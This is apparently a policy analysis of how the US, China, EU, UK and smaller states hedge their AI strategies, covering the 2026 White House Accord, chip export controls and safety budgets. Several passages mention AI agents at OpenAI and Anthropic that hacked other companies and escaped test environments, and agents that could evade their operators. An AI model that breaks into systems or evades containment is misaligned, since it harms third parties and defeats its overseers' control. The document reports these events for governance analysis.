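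Agreement between people with opposing views is more informative than agreement between people who already think alike. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to remain a normal technology, while Cass-Beggs and da Mota want governments to prepare for a superintelligence that nobody can control. Both pairs support stronger defences against cyberattacks, so that recommendation does not depend on either forecast being right. The two pairs disagree about limiting the spread of dangerous models, which Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend and Narayanan and Kapoor reject as a substitute for resilience.

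## National strategies in practice

Most governments have committed money to AI and passed laws on it without stating whether they expect it to remain a tool or become transformative. An outsider can still learn a good deal about each strategy by asking which future it mainly suits, how it hedges against the other, what would make the government change course, and which decisions the government could not reverse.

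### The United States

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a race for "global dominance" and predicts an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once. Taken literally, this prediction describes transformative AI, but most of the plan's measures suit a world where AI is a tool. The plan treats slow adoption, especially in large organisations and health care, as the main bottleneck. It proposes sandboxes where firms can test AI, technical standards for particular industries, and access to language models for every federal employee whose work could benefit. The plan's online summary attributes economic growth to the uses of technology, which is close to Ding's theory. The White House also expects AI to complement American workers, not replace them, but transformative AI would probably prove this wrong.

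The plan includes several hedges. The Pentagon's research agency is to fund work on understanding and controlling AI systems. The stated reason is that commanders cannot rely on systems whose behaviour nobody can predict, so the work is useful whether AI remains a tool or becomes transformative. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's evaluation body, is to test whether frontier models can help with cyberattacks and weapons. Research institutions that receive federal money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. A new labour research hub would plan for "a range of potential AI impact levels".

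The plan does not specify when officials should switch from preparing for one future to preparing for the other. Intelligence agencies would track foreign frontier projects and CAISI would keep its tests up to date, so officials might well receive warnings. But the plan lists no capability, accident or level of unemployment that would require them to make a decision.

Two of the plan's policies would be hard to reverse. The first encourages open-weight models and leaves each release decision to the developer. The second has the Defense Department list tasks suitable for automation and "permanently transition" each one to AI as quickly as practicable once AI can do it. Jackson advises keeping manual systems working, but the plan does not call for a fallback.

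Two directives of June 2026 added to the hedge. One is an executive order that the White House described in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Agencies will develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and developers of qualifying models can volunteer to give the government early access. The benchmark is a signpost, but the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance before release. The order would therefore give officials no power to stop a company from publishing the weights of a model that did alarmingly well on the benchmark.

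The other directive is a memorandum on the armed forces and intelligence agencies, which the White House summarised in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The memorandum speeds up adoption, but requires several suppliers and a yearly review of key guidance. It also creates a reserve of outside experts, much like the one Winter and Bullock propose. One clause requires anyone, including the developer, to get approval before disabling or modifying an AI system that American forces depend on. This protects soldiers from a supplier withdrawing its product in a dispute, but it could also delay a developer's response to a newly discovered dangerous fault.

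### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their agents had hacked other companies, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which later announcements list as SpaceX. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is just Trump's preferred name for AI. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the one-page text sets out four levels of checks on the companies, including assessments by outsiders and supervision by independent directors. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

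The Accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The wording on boards is weaker. Each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

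A company can meet the December deadlines without any model becoming safer, because hiring an auditor is only the start of an audit. Stan points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The Accord also leaves out some important developers. Amazon, which makes the best American open-weight model by Raschka's measure, is not among the six.

The Accord could still become a useful hedge, because it mentions future "laws or regulations" and a government task force is following up on it. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. It has commissioned a report on cyberattacks, biosecurity and control of models, and plans a system for laboratories to report breaches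 and other incidents early. The Biden administration's abandoned reporting rule had a similar purpose but would have been compulsory.

The White House AI task force discussed no new laws at its first meeting. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, intends to assess the risks while preventing excessive regulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). The public may want the government to do more. In a September poll that The Straits Times cites in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 73 per cent of Americans worried that AI companies had done too little to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought slower development would be good.

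### American exports

The Action Plan recommends two export policies. The first is for American companies to sell allies everything from chips to finished applications, so that those countries do not turn to China. The second is for the government to keep advanced chips from adversaries, perhaps with features that confirm a chip's location, and to extend its controls to the components of chip-making machines. The two policies are compatible as long as officials can distinguish allied buyers from adversaries.

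Washington has pursued the sales policy energetically. In February 2026, an American delegation to the India AI Impact Summit offered partners "sovereign" AI technology and rejected global governance of AI (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). The delegation's leader, Michael Kratsios, recalled Vice President Vance's effort to move the discussion "from safety to opportunity" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

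The United States has both loosened and tightened its controls on AI chip exports. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the government received a quarter of the revenue. Eleven months later the Commerce Department tightened the rules with restrictions on chips for third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and new licence requirements for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The aim was to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in data centres abroad, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026), and the change came just before talks between Trump and Xi Jinping.

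EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on 19 November, while House Democrats were demanding records about a suspected diversion of Nvidia chips through Singapore. Officials can change such a rule within weeks, but they cannot recover the chips already sold or the models that buyers trained on them. Frequent changes also make American policy harder to predict, which gives foreign governments more reason to look for another supplier.

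### China

The State Council, China's cabinet, launched its AI Plus programme in August 2025. The council wants AI devices, agents and similar applications to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, in fields including industry, science and public services. These are the most ambitious adoption targets of any large country, but the council did not define penetration. Officials could probably meet the targets by counting every phone with an AI assistant, though such light use adds little to productivity.

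China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 continues AI Plus. In its October 2025 recommendations for the plan, the Communist Party leadership also called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and basic software. The state had already created a 344 billion yuan chip investment fund in 2024 and an AI fund of about 60 billion yuan in early 2025.

Analysts read this record in two ways. In one reading, Beijing is racing to the frontier of AI, and AI Plus is the civilian half of the effort. The chip funds support this reading, as does military-civil fusion, a policy Segal describes as a way to move technologies such as AI quickly into the armed forces. Segal also thinks the party sets the direction for private companies. In September 2025, the chief executive of one such company, Alibaba, presented artificial superintelligence as its goal. Alibaba had already promised to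 spend 380 billion yuan on computing and AI over three years.

In the other reading, Beijing expects AI to resemble electricity and wants to spread it faster than anyone else. The official targets are for the number of users, and none sets a date for reaching superintelligence. Chinese companies also publish the weights of their best models, which a government would be unlikely to allow if it thought those models would soon determine the balance of power.

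These policies are weak evidence for either reading of China's intentions, because China has had far less computing power than the United States. A country short of chips would emphasise applications and use free releases to win customers whether or not it wanted to race. A choice that required Beijing to give something up would be better evidence. The first reading would become much more likely if the government concentrated scarce chips in one or two secret projects, or stopped companies from publishing their strongest weights. If it kept sending new chips to hospitals and factories after the shortage eased, the second reading would become much more likely.

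China's safety rules began mostly as content controls. Since August 2023, providers of public generative AI services that could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Later measures address larger dangers. The 2025 national emergency plan includes AI incidents, an official safety framework of September 2025 discusses loss of human control, and AI Plus calls for officials to assess the risk to jobs. But the 2023 rules leave out the models that matter most in a race, because they do not cover systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public.

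China's government has not published criteria for when it would abandon its current AI strategy. Its leaders can change policy faster than the US Congress can, as they showed when they restricted the country's internet companies in 2020 and 2021, and they could do so without warning. However, they could not recall model weights that had already been openly released, and they might find it hard to withdraw AI agents from public services after local officials had spent years competing to install them.

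### The European Union

Most of the EU's AI Act suits a world in which AI remains a tool. It regulates AI largely by use, with the strictest duties for "high-risk" purposes such as recruitment, credit and policing. Separately, the Commission's Apply AI strategy of October 2025 directs about €1 billion towards adoption in industry and public services, and an earlier plan aims to raise €20 billion from public and private sources for up to five very large computing centres.

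The EU AI Act hedges with a separate chapter on general-purpose models. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission had gained the power on 2 August to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can change that threshold without a new act of parliament.

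The EU has meanwhile loosened its rules for ordinary uses. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review. Part of this change is permanent, because the Act generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin unless their makers significantly change the design, although public authorities eventually have to comply. Any system that a private firm adopts during the delay may therefore stay exempt for as long as it runs without such a change.

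The containment failures at Anthropic and OpenAI are the first serious test of the new powers. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these incidents, because it exempts research before a model goes on sale. If they are right, Europe's law, like China's, would apply only from release and would not cover the acceleration METR measured or the escapes from test environments, which happened inside companies.

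The Commission could find this out only by bringing a case, which is a good reason to bring one now. A ruling would have few downsides if AI remained a tool, and if AI became transformative, legislators would at least know in time that they had to change the law.

### The United Kingdom

Britain has separated its main plan from its hedge more clearly than the other governments. The *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which the government adopted in January 2025, focuses on growth. It promises twenty times as much public computing capacity by 2030, zones where developers can build data centres more easily, and a public sector that tries AI tools on a small scale before buying them widely. The hedge is the AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, which studies what the most capable models could do if people misused them or lost control of them. Its measurements of open-weight models are useful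 to any government, whether it expects AI to remain a tool or become transformative.

AISI can issue a warning, but when the government adopted the plan, AISI could not compel a company to hand over a model or delay a release. It depended on companies' goodwill and ministers' willingness to act. No published rule connects AISI's findings to the adoption plan. If AISI reported that the kind of agents hospitals were buying could evade their operators, the health service would need a separate decision to stop buying them.

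Britain's dependence on American suppliers is probably the hardest part of its strategy to reverse. In December 2025 Washington reportedly suspended a technology deal with Britain over British food standards, which Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) cite in *The AI Divide* as an example of how fragile access to American technology can be. Britain can offer its expertise in testing in return for access, as long as American companies continue to find AISI's work useful.

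### The trap for everyone else

Winter-Levy and Leicht argue that countries without frontier developers face a strategic trap. The United States and China hold 90 per cent of the world's computing power, and other states access the best models through services that a foreign government could cut off. Avoiding AI offers these states no protection, because their citizens will suffer from cybercrime and lost jobs whether or not they share the gains. Losing access would do limited damage today, since few hospitals or power grids need frontier AI to function, but the damage will grow as they come to depend on it.

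They describe three ways to secure access. A country can ally closely with one of the two great powers, as Britain has. It can court both, as Malaysia does, which works while markets stay open but becomes dangerous if the world divides into blocs. Or it can try to build its own frontier models, as France says it is doing, at the risk of spending heavily and ending up in an unprofitable second tier. A country also needs something that the great powers cannot easily replace. The best example is the Dutch company ASML, whose machines every maker of advanced chips needs. Data is a weaker asset, because a buyer that has copied it no longer needs the seller.

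They advise governments to hedge by watching the technology closely and avoiding any path that would exclude imported frontier AI, since nobody knows whether second-best models will be good enough.

Open-weight models are the most serious problem for the argument. Winter-Levy and Leicht write that a country cannot stockpile AI, but it can download an open model and run it for as long as its chips last. They also assume that followers trail the frontier by a year or so, but by December 2026 the best open-weight model trailed it by about three months. If AI remains a tool, a ministry that loses access to the leading service and falls back on a slightly older model is only inconvenienced.

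Ding's history is also evidence against the trap if AI remains a tool, since countries have gained a great deal from technologies that others invented. Segal reports that middle powers hope to benefit from AI in the same way. But Segal shares the pessimism about transformative AI, whose ability to improve itself could put the leaders permanently out of reach.

The bargaining argument also has a weakness. ASML's position is strong, but its machines contain American components, and the Dutch government restricted sales to China after American pressure. Owning an asset that both sides need may protect a country from being cut off completely but still leave it little freedom. The figure of 90 per cent may also exaggerate the concentration. Epoch AI's count of computing power acquired since 2022 puts the two countries' share at 82 per cent, which would leave 18 per cent for everyone else instead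 of 10.

### Three smaller hedges

The United Arab Emirates has used its money to get close to the frontier of AI. UAE Preferred, which reprints an official release, describes the first meeting of an American-Emirati working group on AI in March 2026, with officials from the departments that control trade and defence. The Emirates also help fund the Stargate data-centre project and invest in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The shares are an unusual hedge, because they would pay best if AI companies captured much of the world's income. They protect the country's wealth better than its security, since the American government could withhold a model without the shareholders' consent. The alliance also reduced the country's other options, as G42, the leading Emirati AI company, gave up its Chinese investments and equipment to reassure Washington.

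India has put most effort into building computing capacity at home. In March 2024 its government approved a five-year AI mission of about 103.72 billion rupees, and the largest share pays for chips that researchers and start-ups can rent cheaply. These chips allow India to keep essential services running on an open model if a foreign company withdraws its service, but it still depends on imports for the chips themselves.

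An invented example shows when such a fallback is worth having. Suppose a foreign AI service gives a country 100 points of benefit a year, and losing it for a year would remove that benefit and cause disruption equal to a further loss of 200 points. A domestic substitute would provide 80 points in a cut-off year and prevent the disruption, but costs 3 points a year to keep ready. It is worth keeping if the yearly chance of a cut-off is above about 1 per cent. If few services depended on AI and the disruption amounted to only 20 points, the threshold would be 3 per cent. A national frontier model that provided 90 points but cost 60 a year would be worse than the substitute even in a cut-off year.

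Singapore has concentrated on shared evaluation. Its safety institute has tested models jointly with institutes in Britain, Japan and other countries, which lets a small state learn about dangers that it could not study alone. In September 2026 Singapore also proposed a United Nations framework convention on AI safety, but diplomacy has been moving away from safety. MeriTalk contrasts the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which focused on safety, with the New Delhi Declaration of 2026, which favours "industry-led voluntary measures". The G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026) is mainly about productivity and growth. Joint testing can continue without a treaty, but it needs access to models, which American and Chinese companies control.

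### What the budgets fund

Few governments publish figures that separate adoption, computing and safety. The table shows those that do, at least partly. The programmes differ in length and purpose, so comparisons within each row are more reliable than comparisons between countries.

| Government and programme | Adoption | Computing | Safety and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2024 budget, five years | C$300 million | C$2 billion | C$50 million |
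| India, 2024 AI mission, five years | 689 crore rupees for applications | 4,563 crore rupees | 20 crore rupees |
| European Union, plans of 2025 | About €1 billion | €20 billion, partly private | About €9 million for outside safety tests |
| United Kingdom, 2025 plans | No separate figure | About £1 billion | About £66 million a year for AISI |
| United States | No separate figure | Mostly private | Up to $10 million for its evaluation body in 2024 |

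Canada planned to spend 40 times as much on computing as on its safety institute, and India more than 220 times as much on computing as on safe and trustworthy AI. Both governments' priorities could still be right, because chips are expensive and a good evaluation team needs only a few dozen people. The absolute amounts are more worrying. India's safety budget is about four crore rupees a year, less than half a million dollars, which would barely pay for a small team with access to frontier models. Britain, a middle-sized country, spends much more on its institute.

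Segal puts US federal spending on AI research outside defence at roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, and US private investment at more than $109 billion in 2024, about 33 times as much. Doubling the federal research budget would therefore have little effect on the speed of development, but a much smaller sum spent on evaluators would greatly improve what the government knows about AI. China's investment funds are public, but its government does not publish a total for safety spending.

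### Hedges by design and by accident

A government that both promotes and restricts AI may be hedging deliberately, or it may have two agencies that disagree. If the hedge is accidental, nobody maintains it. It lasts only until one agency prevails, and no official is responsible for using it if AI develops in a way the government did not expect.

A designed hedge has an owner, its own budget and a decision its findings are meant to inform. AISI has the first two. The American hacking benchmark has an owner and leads to an offer of early access, but not to a decision about release. The EU's chapter on general-purpose models comes closest to having all three, provided the research exemption does not exclude the cases that matter.

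Some policies that appear contradictory are consistent. Europe has decided to delay duties for ordinary AI while investigating frontier companies, which is roughly what a government would do if it wanted to address different risks at different speeds. It probably arrived at these policies through separate arguments about competitiveness and safety, so one could easily change without the other. American chip policy is harder to defend. The United States licenses direct sales to China but bans Chinese use of the same kind of chip in other countries. Both measures might make sense as bargaining positions, but they do not follow from any single view of how fast rivals can catch up.

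The treatment of Anthropic is a clearer case of government agencies contradicting each other. According to Segal, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk while American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran. Months later, Anthropic's chief executive signed the Accord at the White House. A company in that position has less reason to report its failures candidly, because it cannot know which part of the government will use the report or for what purpose.

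Two of the 2026 documents could also conflict. The Accord calls for companies to keep their models from breaking into other systems, while the June memorandum requires approval before anyone modifies a model on which the armed forces depend. If a laboratory found that a military version of its model was misbehaving, the laboratory might have to wait for an official's permission to fix it. The task force could resolve this before February by naming someone who can give that permission at any hour.
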